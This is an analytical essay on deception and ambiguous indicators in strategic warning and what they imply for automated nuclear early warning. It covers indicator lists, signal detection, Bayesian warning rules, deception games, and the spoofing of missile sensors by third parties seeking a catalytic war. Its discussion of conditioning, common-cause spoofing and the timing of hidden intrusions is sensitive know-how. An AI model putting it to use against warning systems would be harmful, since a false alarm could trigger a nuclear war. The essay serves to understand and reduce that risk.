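# Deception and Ambiguous Indicators in Strategic Warning, and What They Mean for Automated Nuclear Early Warning

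## How strategic warning works and the two ways it fails

Strategic warning is notice, hours to months ahead, that an enemy may be preparing to attack. It became a specialised branch of intelligence work only in the late 1940s, when American officials still remembered Pearl Harbor and the Soviet blockade of Berlin made them fear another surprise. The National Intelligence University (2024), which serves American intelligence officers, describes warning as something intelligence services communicate to prompt a response that prevents the threat or at least lessens it. With enough notice, an army can call up its reserves, a fleet can leave harbour, and diplomats can look for a settlement.

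Tactical warning is notice that an attack has begun or is about to. Cynthia Grabo, who had spent thirty years as a warning analyst for the US Department of Defense, writes in *Warning Intelligence* (1987) that warning becomes tactical once the attacking forces are already moving or nobody can call them back. She thinks such late notice is useful mainly to military commanders, because it leaves political leaders almost no time to make decisions.

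A government can have strategic warning of an attack without immediate warning that it is about to begin. In 1945 the Japanese army in Manchuria watched Soviet forces build up for about seven months. Grabo recounts in *Strategic Warning* that the Japanese correctly judged that the Soviet Union would attack, and by July had worked out that it would be ready at any time after 1 August. But they had no immediate warning when the attack came around midnight on 8 August.

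### Lists, satellites and radars

The main tool of strategic warning is the indicator list. *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002), a textbook first written as a classified manual in the early 1970s, defines an indicator as a step that an adversary should or may take in preparing for war. An indication is information that the adversary is taking that step. American agencies began drawing up indicator lists for the Soviet Union in about 1948, and the lists grew long. A list may break mobilisation into a dozen or more separate actions, each specific enough for someone in the field to look for.

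Before it attacks, any army must supply its troops, move or alert them, and issue the order. Analysts who compile indicator lists start from these steps, then add what they know of the particular country's military doctrine and what that country did in its last real crisis. Grabo thought no amount of theory could replace the record of actual behaviour. The Soviet-led invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968 prompted analysts to refine their lists for the Soviet bloc in several ways.

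Grabo also acknowledged that an indicator list can do little by itself. Even a major mobilisation may involve only a small fraction of the entries, and the best collection system will observe a smaller fraction still. Analysts once sorted the entries into long-range, intermediate and short-range preparations to estimate how near an attack was, but experience made them give this up. Some of the Soviet units that invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968 had mobilised and moved to the border in early May, then waited more than three months, whereas the preparations for suppressing the Hungarian revolt in 1956 took a few days. Ticking off items, she wrote, "has never produced warning, and it never will", so somebody still has to judge what they mean.

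The timing of an attack is also hard to predict because the most visible preparations may end weeks beforehand. An army can hardly conceal the movement of whole divisions and their supplies, but the remaining steps of holding staff conferences, issuing ammunition and giving the final order leave few traces. Analysts therefore often see less evidence just before an attack, and those who read only the latest reports may conclude that the danger is passing.

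Tactical warning of a missile attack comes from machines and arrives much faster than strategic warning. American satellites carry infrared sensors that detect the heat of rocket engines. In a launch timeline by Global Zero (2020), a group that campaigns against nuclear weapons, a satellite detects the plume of a Russian missile one minute into the engines' four-to-seven-minute burn. Ground stations process the data and send them to the commands responsible for warning and for nuclear forces. Radars in Greenland, Britain, Alaska, California and Massachusetts can then detect the missiles in mid-flight, about ten minutes after launch according to *All the King's Weapons* (Knight-Boyle, 2025), a study of American launch authority. Because heat sensors and radars work on different physical principles, the United States looks for agreement between them before it treats an attack as real. Officials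 call this rule dual phenomenology.

Sources differ on what to call these two kinds of warning and how to define them. Grabo regretted that strategic warning had no single accepted definition. For years the Joint Chiefs of Staff defined it as notice that hostilities "may be imminent", which she thought misleading because analysts can often judge an attack probable long before it is close. A 2011 instruction from US Strategic Command, which is in charge of American nuclear forces, keeps the word "imminent" and adds that the notice may come "minutes, hours, days, or longer" before hostilities start. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16*, points out that this departs from how nuclear analysts usually use the term and can conflate a radar report with an intelligence estimate. Copple (2024), in *The Fallacy of Unambiguous Warning*, describes a scheme with an "operational"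 level between strategic and tactical, and counts as tactical warning the field hospitals that Russia set up near the Ukrainian border in February 2022, days before it invaded. The Pentagon has recently moved to the terms "warning of war" and "warning of attack". Readers of an official paper therefore need to check whether "strategic warning" there means minutes or months of notice.

### Signal, noise and the threshold

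Suppose an army builds a field hospital near a neighbour's border. The neighbour's analysts have "field hospitals" on their indicator list because an attacker needs beds for its wounded. If the army means to attack, the report of the hospital is a signal, information that truly points to a coming attack. If the army has come for an exercise and its doctors want practice, the report is noise, the irrelevant or misleading information that surrounds the signals. The tents look the same on an aerial photograph in both cases. The historian Roberta Wohlstetter made these terms familiar with a study of Pearl Harbor, where, according to RAND's *Roberta Wohlstetter* (2019), Americans failed to see the signals amid the noise.

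The neighbour's government must set a threshold for how strong the evidence has to be before it gives a warning. If the hospital alone is enough, the government will often mobilise against exercises, and each such warning without an attack is a false alarm. If it also requires ammunition trains and cancelled leave, it will have fewer false alarms but a greater risk of a miss, an attack without a warning. With the same evidence, it can reduce one error only by accepting more of the other. To reduce both, it needs better evidence, some step that attackers take and armies on exercise do not.

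Sensor operators face the same choice. The Strategic Command instruction that Hayes analyses describes detection as picking out a launch against a background that includes the aurora and the glare of the sun. According to the instruction, operators can adjust the rate of anomalous reports but can never bring it to zero. It calls a report of a missile event that did not occur a "false report", and a report of a real event that an operator fails to release a "mission failure".

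The right threshold depends on how much harm the response itself would do. Grabo suggests that if analysts had judged in early December 1941 that there was even a ten per cent chance of an attack on Pearl Harbor, commanders would probably have dispersed the fleet. They would have been right to, since moving ships does far less harm than losing them. She did not conclude that analysts should always assume the worst, since people would soon stop listening to analysts who did.

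Ikani (2025) argues in *Beyond the Binary* that warning outcomes lie on a spectrum from success to failure. The Japanese army in Manchuria would fall somewhere in the middle, because it was right about the enemy, the front and the approximate date but was still surprised on the night of the attack. "False alarm" and "miss" are still useful terms if one specifies what the warning was supposed to cover.

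### From enemy action to decision

Copple uses the strategist Thomas Mahnken's four steps that lead from an enemy's action to a government's response. The Russian field hospitals of 2022 can show how a piece of information moves through these steps.

Intelligence services can fail to collect evidence of what an enemy is doing because the enemy hides it. Western observers saw the Russian hospitals, but they might have missed them if Russia had hidden them as Japan hid its carriers in 1941. The Japanese fleet sailed for Hawaii in radio silence while stations ashore sent false radio traffic. Collection can also fail because the services are looking elsewhere. In 1973, Israel's head of military intelligence was monitoring Egyptian airfields because he expected a war to open with air strikes, but Egypt had planned to send ground forces across the Suez Canal.

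Analysts must then interpret the information collected. In 2022 the American and British services had been warning of an invasion for three months, so a hospital fitted what they already believed. Prior belief can just as easily lead people to dismiss a real warning. An hour before the attack on Pearl Harbor, radar operators on Oahu detected and reported a large group of approaching aircraft. The duty officer took them for American bombers due from the mainland and told the operators to disregard them. Grabo holds that most warning failures happen this way, because people fit new information to ideas they already have and need a large amount of unambiguous evidence before they will even consider an alternative.

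At the third step, the interpretation reaches people with the power to act, who may not accept it. Russia massed its troops in view of all Europe, yet Copple writes that Germany and France were caught off guard because they refused to believe Vladimir Putin was serious. Language is part of the trouble, because American analysts attach high, moderate or low confidence to their judgments, and officials outside intelligence often do not know what separates moderate from high. Copple attended a planning meeting where military officers argued for more than ninety minutes about what would count as "unambiguous" warning and disagreed more at the end than at the start. Grabo considers a warning useless if it stays in the analyst's head. The decision-maker must know he has been warned and trust the people who warned him enough to act.

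The fourth step is his response. He can do the right thing, the wrong thing or nothing. The American commanders in Hawaii received a war warning on 27 November 1941 and waited for information that would clarify it. Israel had planned to call up reserves at least two days before any war, but it ordered a partial call-up only on the morning of 6 October 1973, the day the war began. Acting is also dangerous, since a large mobilisation may deter an undecided enemy or may frighten him into striking first.

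Misses are common even among competent services because a correct response requires all four steps to go right. If each step went right nine times in ten, independently of the others, the whole chain would produce a correct response only about two times in three (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). These figures are invented, but the same reasoning applies to any chain in which every step must work. A mistaken report does its full damage only if it gets past the analysts, convinces the decision-makers and leads them to act, so each step is also a chance to stop a false alarm. Shortening the chain therefore makes misses less likely but false alarms more dangerous, because there are fewer chances to stop them.

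### How an opponent can cause either failure

An opponent can also create noise deliberately, to cause either error. To cause a miss, an army may hide its field hospital, or it may build one every autumn for an exercise and take it down again, until the neighbour's analysts stop mentioning it. This second method is called conditioning. Egypt used it before the 1973 war, holding yearly manoeuvres near the Suez Canal. To cause a false alarm, an army can put up rows of empty tents so that its neighbour pays to mobilise against an attack that isn't coming.

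Grabo distinguishes two kinds of deception. Misdirection leads the victim to a confident but wholly wrong conclusion, while ambiguity-increasing deception presents so many plausible explanations that he cannot choose among them. Either can produce surprise. Simple ruses have often been enough, such as describing a deployment as an exercise or offering talks on the eve of an attack.

The two failures also reinforce each other. After several false alarms, people respond more weakly to the next warning, which is called the cry-wolf effect. An attacker who causes false alarms, whether on purpose or merely by postponing an attack, therefore makes a miss more likely. With missiles, however, a state that faked a nuclear attack by its own forces would invite retaliation, so the culprit is more likely to be someone else. *Presidential Decision Time Regarding Nuclear Weapons Employment* (Chambers,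 Warden and colleagues, 2019), a study for the Pentagon, mentions the risk that a third party might break into the American missile-warning system and inject false information. Feeding a sensor or data system a false signal that looks real is called spoofing.

### Launch on warning

A false alarm would do the most harm if it led to launch on warning, which means firing nuclear weapons on the report of an attack, before any warhead has exploded. American officials more often say "launch under attack", which the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington non-profit, defines as launching land-based missiles after the enemy has launched its missiles but before they strike.

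Short flight times tempt officials to act quickly. An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes from Russia to the continental United States, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Who Can Start Nuclear War*; a missile from a submarine close to the coast would take less. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alerting Debate Towards Maximizing Presidential Decision Time* puts the time needed to fire back at two minutes for American land-based missiles and twelve for those on submarines. Out of thirty minutes, that leaves at most twenty-eight or eighteen to detect and assess an apparent attack, reach and brief the president, and let him decide. If officials wait for radar data as a second source, a third of the flight is over before they get it. Knight-Boyle reports expert estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to choose.

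Only missiles in silos create this pressure, because they can neither hide nor move. Submarines on patrol are very hard to find, and bombers can take off and go elsewhere. A president who believed that hundreds of warheads were heading for the silos would have to launch the missiles or expect to lose them. Chambers and colleagues stress that several administrations have had a policy of not relying on launching before the warheads arrive, and that the pressure would be high only in a massive attack on American nuclear forces that seemed likely to succeed. They still want to keep the option, arguing that an enemy who cannot count on catching the missiles in their silos has less reason to attack. This argument has some force, but they also judge that Russia could almost certainly not destroy a large part of the American arsenal while the submarines stay hidden, so it would face heavy retaliation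 whether or not the silos were empty. Knight-Boyle sees a "use-it-or-lose-it" mindset in the posture that may predispose a president to launch.

A needless mobilisation is expensive, disrupts the economy and alarms the public, and in a tense moment it can start a dangerous round of countermoves, but the government can send the reservists home. Nobody can recall or disarm a ballistic missile in flight, and the country it was aimed at would see a real attack, whatever had prompted the launch. A ten per cent chance of attack was reason enough to disperse a fleet. Launching missiles on the same odds would, nine times in ten, start a nuclear war when no attack was under way. Waiting also has terrible consequences if the attack is real, as the Council on Foreign Relations acknowledges, but a president who rides out the first strike will know that the attack happened and can retaliate with the forces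 that remain.

Chambers and colleagues consider a massive launch in response to no threat at all extremely unlikely. They write that no past false missile warning reached the point of a presidential decision, and they worry more about misjudgment in the middle of a war. One safeguard they cite is that analysts weigh a missile report against the international situation, so strategic warning affects how they interpret tactical warning. In June 1950, American intelligence did not expect North Korea to invade the South, and so it interpreted the last preparations it detected as exercises. When no attack is expected, this tendency to read evidence in light of expectations protects against a faulty computer or a spoofed signal. In a crisis, when strategic warning has already led officials to expect an attack, it makes a false report of missiles easier to believe.

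## What probability and game theory say about warning

A field hospital near the border may mean an attack or an exercise, and a government that sees one has to decide how much to raise its estimate of the chance of attack. Probability theory covers this decision when the evidence is merely noisy, and game theory covers the harder case where an opponent has arranged it.

### Overlapping distributions

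Radar engineers and psychologists developed signal detection theory in the mid-twentieth century. It describes the trade-off between misses and false alarms with two curves. Suppose analysts count the active indicators on their list each month. In this invented example, the count averages 10 in peaceful months and 16 in the month before an attack. In both cases the counts follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 3, so about two-thirds of them fall within 3 of the average. The curves overlap, and a count of 13 is equally likely under both.

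If the government warns whenever the count reaches 13, it gives a false alarm in 16 per cent of peaceful months and misses 16 per cent of attacks. Raising the threshold to 16 cuts false alarms to about 2 per cent of peaceful months, but the government misses half of all attacks. Lowering it to 10 cuts missed attacks to about 2 per cent, but the government gives a false alarm in half of all peaceful months.

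Both error rates can fall together only if the two curves move further apart. Theorists measure this separation by d′, the distance between the averages divided by the standard deviation. Here d′ is 2. If better collection raised the average count before an attack to 19, d′ would be 3, and a threshold halfway between the averages would reduce both error rates to 7 per cent. An opponent reduces d′ by hiding his preparations, which lowers the average count before an attack, and by holding exercises, which raises the average count in peacetime.

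### The rule for giving a warning

The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is how many times more probable that evidence is if an attack is coming than if none is. By Bayes' theorem, the odds of attack after seeing the evidence equal the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. A government that wants the lowest expected cost should therefore warn when

likelihood ratio > [(1 − p) / p] × [cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss]

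where p is the base rate, the probability of attack before anyone considers the new evidence. The rule comes from comparing two expected losses. Silence risks the cost of a miss, weighted by the probability that an attack is coming. A warning risks the cost of a false alarm, weighted by the probability that none is. The cost of a miss here is only the extra harm that an attack does because nobody was ready. The statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson showed in 1933 that, for any given rate of false alarms, a test on the likelihood ratio produces the fewest misses possible.

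Grabo's remark about Pearl Harbor fits the rule. At a ten per cent chance of attack, dispersing the fleet is worthwhile if a surprise attack would do more than nine times as much harm as a needless dispersal. *Minimization of Attack Risk with Bayesian Detection Criteria* applies the same test to war in general, using data on past combat deaths, and finds that wars with nuclear levels of killing pose a growing risk even as they become less probable. This is a reason to warn early of such a war if the response is to disperse bombers or telephone the other capital, but not if it is to launch missiles.

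The rule also treats the choice as final, but analysts can often wait. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who has seen some signals and must either alert her principal or wait for more information. Her choice depends on whether the signals are independent or correlated, and on how she expects the crisis to develop.

### Conditioning as arithmetic

Suppose border manoeuvres precede 90 per cent of attacks and occur in 5 per cent of peaceful months. The likelihood ratio of manoeuvres is 90/5, or 18. If the base rate is 1 per cent a month, a report of manoeuvres raises the probability of attack to 15 per cent. If a miss would be twenty times as harmful as a false alarm, the rule is to warn when the ratio is above about 5 (99 divided by 20), so the government should warn.

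Suppose the opponent now starts holding harmless manoeuvres, until they occur in 60 per cent of peaceful months. He still needs them before an attack, so the ratio becomes 90/60, or 1.5. A report of manoeuvres now raises the probability of attack only from 1 to 1.5 per cent, far too little to justify a warning. When the attack comes, the government gives no warning, even though it has followed its own rule correctly. Egypt's repeated exercises before October 1973 worked on Israeli analysts in this way, and such exercises can work even when analysts are neither lazy nor dogmatic.

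More reports of manoeuvres will not help the victim, who needs an indicator that the opponent cannot keep repeating, such as the emptying of civilian hospitals along the border. If that step had a likelihood ratio of only 4 and occurred independently of the manoeuvres, the two together would have a ratio of 6, which would again justify a warning. The opponent can most easily condition the victim with things its army already does for training, so those indicators lose their value soonest.

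### One alarm, two alarms and a common cause

The same arithmetic applies to missile sensors, where the base rate is far lower. In an invented example, the probability of a nuclear attack is 1 in 10 million in any hour, and a sensor detects 99 per cent of attacks but also falsely reports one every 100,000 hours. On average, the sensor raises a false alarm about every 11 years, while an attack occurs about every 1,100 years. When the sensor raises an alarm, the chance that an attack is under way is only about 1 per cent, even though the sensor is excellent.

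The reasoning behind dual phenomenology is that a second sensor of the same quality helps greatly if its errors are independent of the first one's. Both would err in the same hour only once in ten billion hours, or over a million years. If both gave an alarm together, the probability of an attack would be about 99.9 per cent.

The multiplication fails if one cause can produce false alarms from both sensors at once, such as a faulty processor that handles both streams of data or an intruder in the computer that displays them. If this happens once in a million hours, or about every 114 years, it is ten times as frequent as an attack, and the probability that two alarms mean an attack falls from 99.9 per cent to about 9 per cent. *Is There a Ghost in the Machine* (2018) summarises a 1987 study by Carter that argued, without these figures, that redundant sensors are very unlikely to err at the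 same time, but that a system whose sensors share a failure mode may defeat its own purpose.

Adding more sensors with the same weakness does not help. Ten of them would all raise the alarm together, leaving the probability of attack at about 9 per cent. An alarm from one more sensor of the same quality, but unaffected by the common cause, would increase it to above 99.9 per cent. The value of extra sensors therefore depends on whether the channels are independent, which is difficult to establish because engineers cannot count the failures they have not yet imagined.

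A crisis makes an attack more likely and also gives others more reason to spoof the sensors. In the table below, a crisis raises the base rate of attack a thousandfold and the rate of common false alarms, including spoofing, by different amounts.

| Situation (invented figures) | Attacks per hour | False alarms on both sensors from a common cause, per hour | Chance that two alarms mean an attack |
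|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, no common cause | 1 in 10 million | none | 99.9% |
| Calm, common cause | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 million | 9% |
| Crisis, no extra spoofing | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 million | 99% |
| Crisis, ten times the common false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 91% |
| Crisis, a thousand times the common false alarms | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 9% |

Officers in a command post would see the same two alarms in every row. They would know from the news that the danger of attack had risen, but their screens would not show how much the danger of spoofing had risen with it. If they adjust for the crisis but not for spoofing, they will be 99 per cent sure of an attack when they should be 9 per cent sure.

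### Misdirection and ambiguity

In *Multidisciplinary Perspectives on Military Deception*, a research report for the CIA, Daniel, Herbig and colleagues (1980) define deception as deliberately misrepresenting reality to gain a competitive advantage. The deceiver tries to shape what the target believes in order to change what the target does, and then to benefit from that change. They insist that a deception's success be judged by its benefit to the deceiver, because the target may believe a lie and still do nothing that helps the deceiver.

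An army's preparations normally become more revealing as the attack approaches, so a deceiver who relies on ambiguity must add false possibilities fast enough to cancel the clues. He tries to make each new report about equally probable under several explanations, which keeps the likelihood ratios near one. The lies must be plausible and suggest dangers too serious for the victim to ignore. The victim may then delay his decision in the hope of better information, or spread his forces thinly over every place that might be attacked. Misdirection instead convinces the victim of one false explanation, so he concentrates his forces in one place and leaves the others uncovered.

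A simple game shows how much each kind helps the attacker. The attacker can strike any one of n places, the defender can protect only one, and an attack on an unprotected place succeeds. If all n are equally credible and the attacker picks at random, the defender guesses right one time in n, so the attack succeeds with probability (n − 1)/n. Neither side can improve on this, since the defender would protect any place the attacker favoured. The attack fails if there is only one credible target, succeeds half the time if there are two, and succeeds 80 per cent of the time if there are five.

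Perfect misdirection would raise that to 100 per cent, so an attacker with five credible targets has four-fifths of what misdirection could give him, without making anyone believe a particular story. The second credible target adds 50 percentage points and the fifth adds only 5. The same reasoning applies to timing. If an army could attack in any of ten weeks and its neighbour can mobilise for only one of them, the neighbour will be unready nine times in ten.

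Deceivers often attempt misdirection even though ambiguity works well. Daniel and colleagues think the larger potential gain attracts them, but expect pure cases to be rare because prudent commanders keep something in reserve against other possibilities. They observe that misdirection usually turns into ambiguity when the victim resists it or delays. An attacker who fails to convince the victim therefore falls back on something close to (n − 1)/n, which limits the risk of trying. Daniel and colleagues place the Allied plan to make Germany expect the 1944 landings at Calais about three-quarters of the way from confusion to perfect misdirection.

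The game assumes that all targets are worth the same and that the defender can protect only one. A defender who can fully protect k of the n targets reduces the attacker's chance to (n − k)/n, and one with a central reserve can do even better by moving it once the attack begins. Defenders can also use ambiguity. In *Cyber Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution and Unverifiable Signaling*, Welburn, Grana and Schwindt (2022) found equilibria, meaning pairs of strategies that neither side wants to change, in which a defender gains by sending noisy signals about how hard it could retaliate.

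### When to lie and when to wait

William Reese, one of the contributors to the volume by Daniel and colleagues, worked out how often a deceiver should lie. A commander called Purple receives a report that Green's tanks are massing in the east. He can believe it and defend the east, or assume a trick and lay an ambush in the west. Splitting his forces would mean certain defeat. If surprise is worth three times as much as an ordinary successful defence, Purple's payoffs are these, and Green's are the opposite:

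| | The report is true | Green planted the report |
|---|---|---|
| Purple believes it | +1 | −3 |
| Purple assumes a trick | −3 | +3 |

Purple could believe every report and gain 1 each time if Green never lied, and would ambush him each time if he always lied. Green does best by lying at random 40 per cent of the time, and Purple's best reply is to disbelieve 40 per cent of reports, also at random. Purple then loses 0.6 on average, so Green wins by lying occasionally, even though most of his reports are true. A source that has usually told the truth may therefore belong to a competent deceiver.

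Green does better still if he can observe how Purple reacts, because he can then call off an attack that would run into an ambush. In Reese's version of this case, Green lies half the time, and Purple's average loss rises from 0.6 to 1. A defender can therefore reduce his losses by keeping secret how he has interpreted a report.

Reese then lets Purple wait. The situation may become clear in time, but if it doesn't, Purple acts too late and suffers the surprise. Purple should never wait if the probability of it becoming clear in time is below one-half, and should usually wait if it is higher. Above about 0.7, the game favours him. Green also lies less as the probability rises, because his lies would probably fail, so Purple can more often take reports at face value.

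Reese uses this to explain why deception succeeds so often. Without further information, every choice open to Purple loses on average, so he is tempted to believe that the situation will soon become clearer. If he overestimates the chance of that, he waits when he should act. The American commanders who waited for clarification before Pearl Harbor made the kind of error Reese describes.

Little evidence exists on whether game theory helps anyone detect a feint. *Predicting Enemy's Actions Improves Commander Decision-Making* (2016) describes software that used stochastic game theory, which deals with conflicts where chance affects each move. In war games where the opposing team attempted nine feints, the software identified four and the human staff identified three. That difference is too small to show that either was better, and the software had information on all the forces on the map, which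 no warning analyst has.

### Jones's lemma and the value of a channel nobody controls

R. V. Jones, the physicist who led British scientific intelligence against Germany in the Second World War, argued that deception becomes harder as the victim gains more channels of information. But within limits, the more of those channels the deceiver controls, the more readily the victim believes him. Later writers called this Jones's lemma.

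Multiplying likelihood ratios shows how coordinated false reports can mislead a victim, and how one piece of evidence the deceiver did not foresee can outweigh them. Suppose three agents report an attack in the north, and the victim thinks each report is five times as probable if it is true than if it is false. If he treats the reports as independent, their combined ratio is 125. But if one enemy officer wrote all three, and would have written them whatever the plan, their combined ratio is actually 1. The victim has mistaken reports with a common cause for independent corroboration. An aerial photograph that the officer did not foresee, and that is 200 times as probable if the attack is coming in the south than if it is coming in the north, outweighs all three reports even if the victim still treats them as independent.

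Reese separates the channels that a deceiver knows about but does not control from those he does not know exist. The deceiver can allow for the known channels by making his story agree with them. He cannot protect himself from the unknown ones even by planning for the worst case, because in that case such a channel has revealed the whole deception and the victim is using the deception against him. A country that publishes every detail of its warning sensors gives up the advantage of having channels that a deceiver does not know about.

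The deceiver must also predict how the victim will combine the reports. Reese concludes that the deceiver needs either a victim who handles information in stable, well-understood ways, or feedback on how the victim is responding. Human intelligence organisations are often too muddled to predict, which gives them some accidental protection. A computer that fuses data by a fixed procedure is stable in the way Reese describes, and an opponent who obtained a copy could test deceptions on it and would hardly need feedback.

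### When to spend a deception

Most resources for surprising an enemy work only once, because using them reveals them. Axelrod (1979), in *The Rational Timing of Surprise*, studied when a government should risk losing such a resource, which might be a double agent, a cracked code or a standard operating procedure that it can suddenly break. A government that acts too early wastes the resource on something minor, but the enemy may discover it if the government waits too long.

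In the model, the best policy is to hold the resource until the stakes pass a threshold. Axelrod illustrates this with a game in which a die roll sets the stakes each round and holding the resource costs money. On average, a player who uses the resource on any roll wins $7, one who waits for a three or better wins $8.25, and one who waits for a six loses $3.

Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, turned the idea into a formula for the value V of a resource:

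V = Pr(s ≥ T) × G(T) / [1 − wP + Pr(s ≥ T) × w × (P − S)]

Here s is the stakes in a given year, T is the threshold for using the resource, and G(T) is the average gain when its owner uses it. Persistence, P, is the chance that the resource survives a year unused, and stealth, S, is the chance that it survives being used. The discount rate, w, is set at 0.9, so a gain next year is worth 90 per cent of the same gain now. In the example, stakes of 1 to 6 are equally likely and stealth is half of persistence. If persistence is 10 per cent, the owner should use the resource at once, whatever the stakes. If persistence is 80 per cent, the owner should wait for stakes of at least 3, and if the resource is certain to survive unused, for stakes of at least 4.

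A few events in international politics matter far more than all the rest. Axelrod and Iliev represent this by letting the stakes double with each face of the die, from 1 to 32, and conclude that such skewed stakes raise the best threshold. Under the same formula, the best threshold for a resource that is sure to last rises from the fourth face to the fifth.

The victim therefore learns little from a source's long record of reliability about how that source will behave in the gravest crisis. A double agent reports truthfully for years because his controllers are saving him, so the likelihood ratio that analysts have learned from routine events is too high for the event they care about most. Axelrod warns that leaders may be most overconfident in predicting their opponents when the stakes are large. He adds that better observation technology may increase the potential for deception. This is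 a reasonable concern, since a government that relies on a sensor loses more when an opponent uses that sensor to deceive it. A government still has to trust something, as Axelrod replied to the sociologist Erving Goffman, who had suggested that nothing ought to be trusted when the stakes are high enough.

An intruder with hidden access to a missile-warning system would hold a resource of this kind and, according to the model, would save it for a crisis. The thousandfold rise in spoofing in the table may be too large or too small, but one should expect some rise.

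Nobody has the numbers needed to apply the model. Paulson and Griffin proposed a rival model in *Better Timing of Cyber Conflict*, partly because many quantities in Axelrod and Iliev's version are difficult to measure. Axelrod also assumes that the stakes do not depend on whether anyone uses the resource. This is reasonable for a double agent in a war already under way, but not for a faked missile attack, which could turn a manageable crisis into a nuclear war.

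### Signals and indices

In *The Logic of Images in International Relations* (1970), which Axelrod cites, the political scientist Robert Jervis distinguished signals from indices. For Jervis, a signal is a message, such as a diplomatic note or a public promise, that a government sends to influence what others think of it. An index is behaviour that observers treat as evidence in itself because they believe it is tied to what a state can do or intends to do. Wohlstetter uses "signal" differently, to mean information that truly points to an attack.

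A government that plans to attack can promise peace as easily as one that does not, so the promise has a likelihood ratio close to 1. Moving an ammunition stockpile to the border has a higher ratio because it is expensive and of little use to a country that does not plan to attack. Indicator lists consist mostly of indices, which are useful only if observers are right to believe that nobody would fake them. An opponent who learns which indices the observers watch can start to produce them on purpose. In conditioning, for example, an opponent repeats manoeuvres without attacking until observers stop treating them as a warning.

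The plume of a large rocket is about as good an index as exists, because only a burning rocket engine produces that much heat in that pattern. But the officer in the command post sees only data that have passed through ground stations, software and communication lines, and someone who can write to those lines can fake the data without firing a rocket.

The Stuxnet worm, which disrupted Iran's enrichment plant at Natanz, attacked an index in this way. Axelrod and Iliev describe how it made centrifuges speed up in short, damaging bursts while keeping the change off the control panel. It escaped detection for 17 months, and the Iranian staff blamed faulty parts, incompetence or sabotage by their own people. Stuxnet shows that a capable state can make operators see something other than what their machine is doing. However, it concealed a real event, which is a different task from inventing one,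 and it targeted an enrichment plant rather than a missile-warning network.

### Who would gain by faking a nuclear attack

A state might fake a launch of its own missiles to make the victim distrust its sensors before a real attack, or to learn how the warning system responds. But even if the chance of retaliation were only one in a thousand, the benefit would have to be at least a thousandth as large as the harm of losing the country. The state could also study the warning system in safer ways.

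The calculation changes for someone whom the retaliation would not hit. Johnson (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomy, and the Risk of Catalytic Nuclear War*, uses the Cold War term "catalytic" for a nuclear war that a third party provokes between two nuclear powers. People feared then that a small or new nuclear state would deliberately set the United States and the Soviet Union against each other and, like a chemical catalyst, come through unchanged. No such war has happened. Johnson thinks it is becoming more plausible, because a third party without nuclear weapons could in theory launch a cyberattack on early-warning satellites and radars. He says this is probably beyond less sophisticated groups for now, but he expects artificial intelligence to make it easier.

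His main example is weaker than the scenario. In 2016 a website falsely reported that Israel had threatened Pakistan with nuclear attack, and Pakistan's defence minister responded on Twitter by reminding Israel that Pakistan had nuclear weapons too. It is disturbing that a fabricated story that cost almost nothing to publish reached a minister. But the story did not pass through any sensor, and the Israeli defence ministry soon denied it.

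*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) analyses a game in which several potential attackers face one defender, who sees only a noisy signal of whether an attack occurred and who was responsible. The defender can raise a false alarm, miss an attack, or blame the wrong party. When one attacker becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects that attacker more and the others less, so the others become more aggressive too. The model predicts that impostors will mimic the most aggressive attackers and those whose attacks are easiest to detect and attribute.

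Both descriptions fit a large nuclear power in a crisis. Baliga and colleagues quote William Lynn, then the US Deputy Secretary of Defense, who said in 2010 that "a missile comes with a return address" and that a computer virus generally does not. A spoofed launch would show where the missile appeared to come from, but not who had put it on the screen.

They also recall that in 1998, while the United States was preparing for possible military action over weapons inspections in Iraq, the Pentagon found intruders in its computer networks. Investigators first blamed Iraq, and a strike team went to Abu Dhabi, where the intrusions seemed to originate. The intruders turned out to be three teenagers in San Francisco and Israel. The expectation of conflict was enough to make investigators suspect Iraq, even though nobody had tried to frame it.

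Baliga and colleagues find that a defender who can commit in advance to a retaliation policy should not promise to hit back harder after every signal, because it may be best to retaliate less when a signal leaves the attacker's identity especially uncertain. Some improvements in attribution can weaken deterrence, such as detecting more attacks whose perpetrators are hard to identify.

Schwartz and Horowitz (2025), in *Out of the Loop*, consider a different argument about commitment. A leader who hands the launch decision to a machine cannot back down, so an opponent may take the threat more seriously. They tested this on British members of Parliament and the public with a scenario in which Russia invades Estonia, and found some, though inconsistent, evidence that automated threats are more credible. They do not recommend building such systems. Their argument depends on an opponent who fears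 the launch. A third party seeking a catalytic war wants the launch, and a machine is more useful to him the more reliably it fires in response to a given pattern of data.

### Where the assumptions fail

Every calculation about missile alarms starts from a base rate that nobody knows. *Bayesian Updating of the Probability of Nuclear Attack* acknowledges that such probabilities may be "fuzzy" because the evidence behind them may be scarce. If the true rate in the invented example were ten times higher, two alarms with a common cause would mean an attack about half the time. If it were ten times lower, they would mean an attack about 1 per cent of the time. Two reasonable officials could differ by that much. The arithmetic cannot settle their disagreement, but it does show that they disagree about the base rate and not about the sensors.

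The rule for warning also treats the base rate of attack as fixed while the government decides. Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, examined how two rational opponents might raise that rate. Each fears that the other may strike out of fear, and each knows the other is thinking the same, so a small initial probability of attack may multiply. A government that responds to a doubtful indicator by putting its missiles on alert gives the other side an indicator of attack too. Any estimate of the harm from a false alarm must therefore include the added risk of a real war.

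Reese's game is zero-sum, so whatever one side loses the other gains. That suits two armies in a battle, but if one nuclear power launches at another by mistake, both lose. They therefore share an interest in correcting a false alarm, and a call from Moscow to say that no missiles are in the air might be worth making. An attacker would make the same call, however, so the likelihood ratio of the words alone is close to 1. An index that the Americans could check for themselves, such as Russian bombers standing unfuelled on their airfields or submarines tied up in port, would be stronger evidence.

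## Histories of surprise attacks

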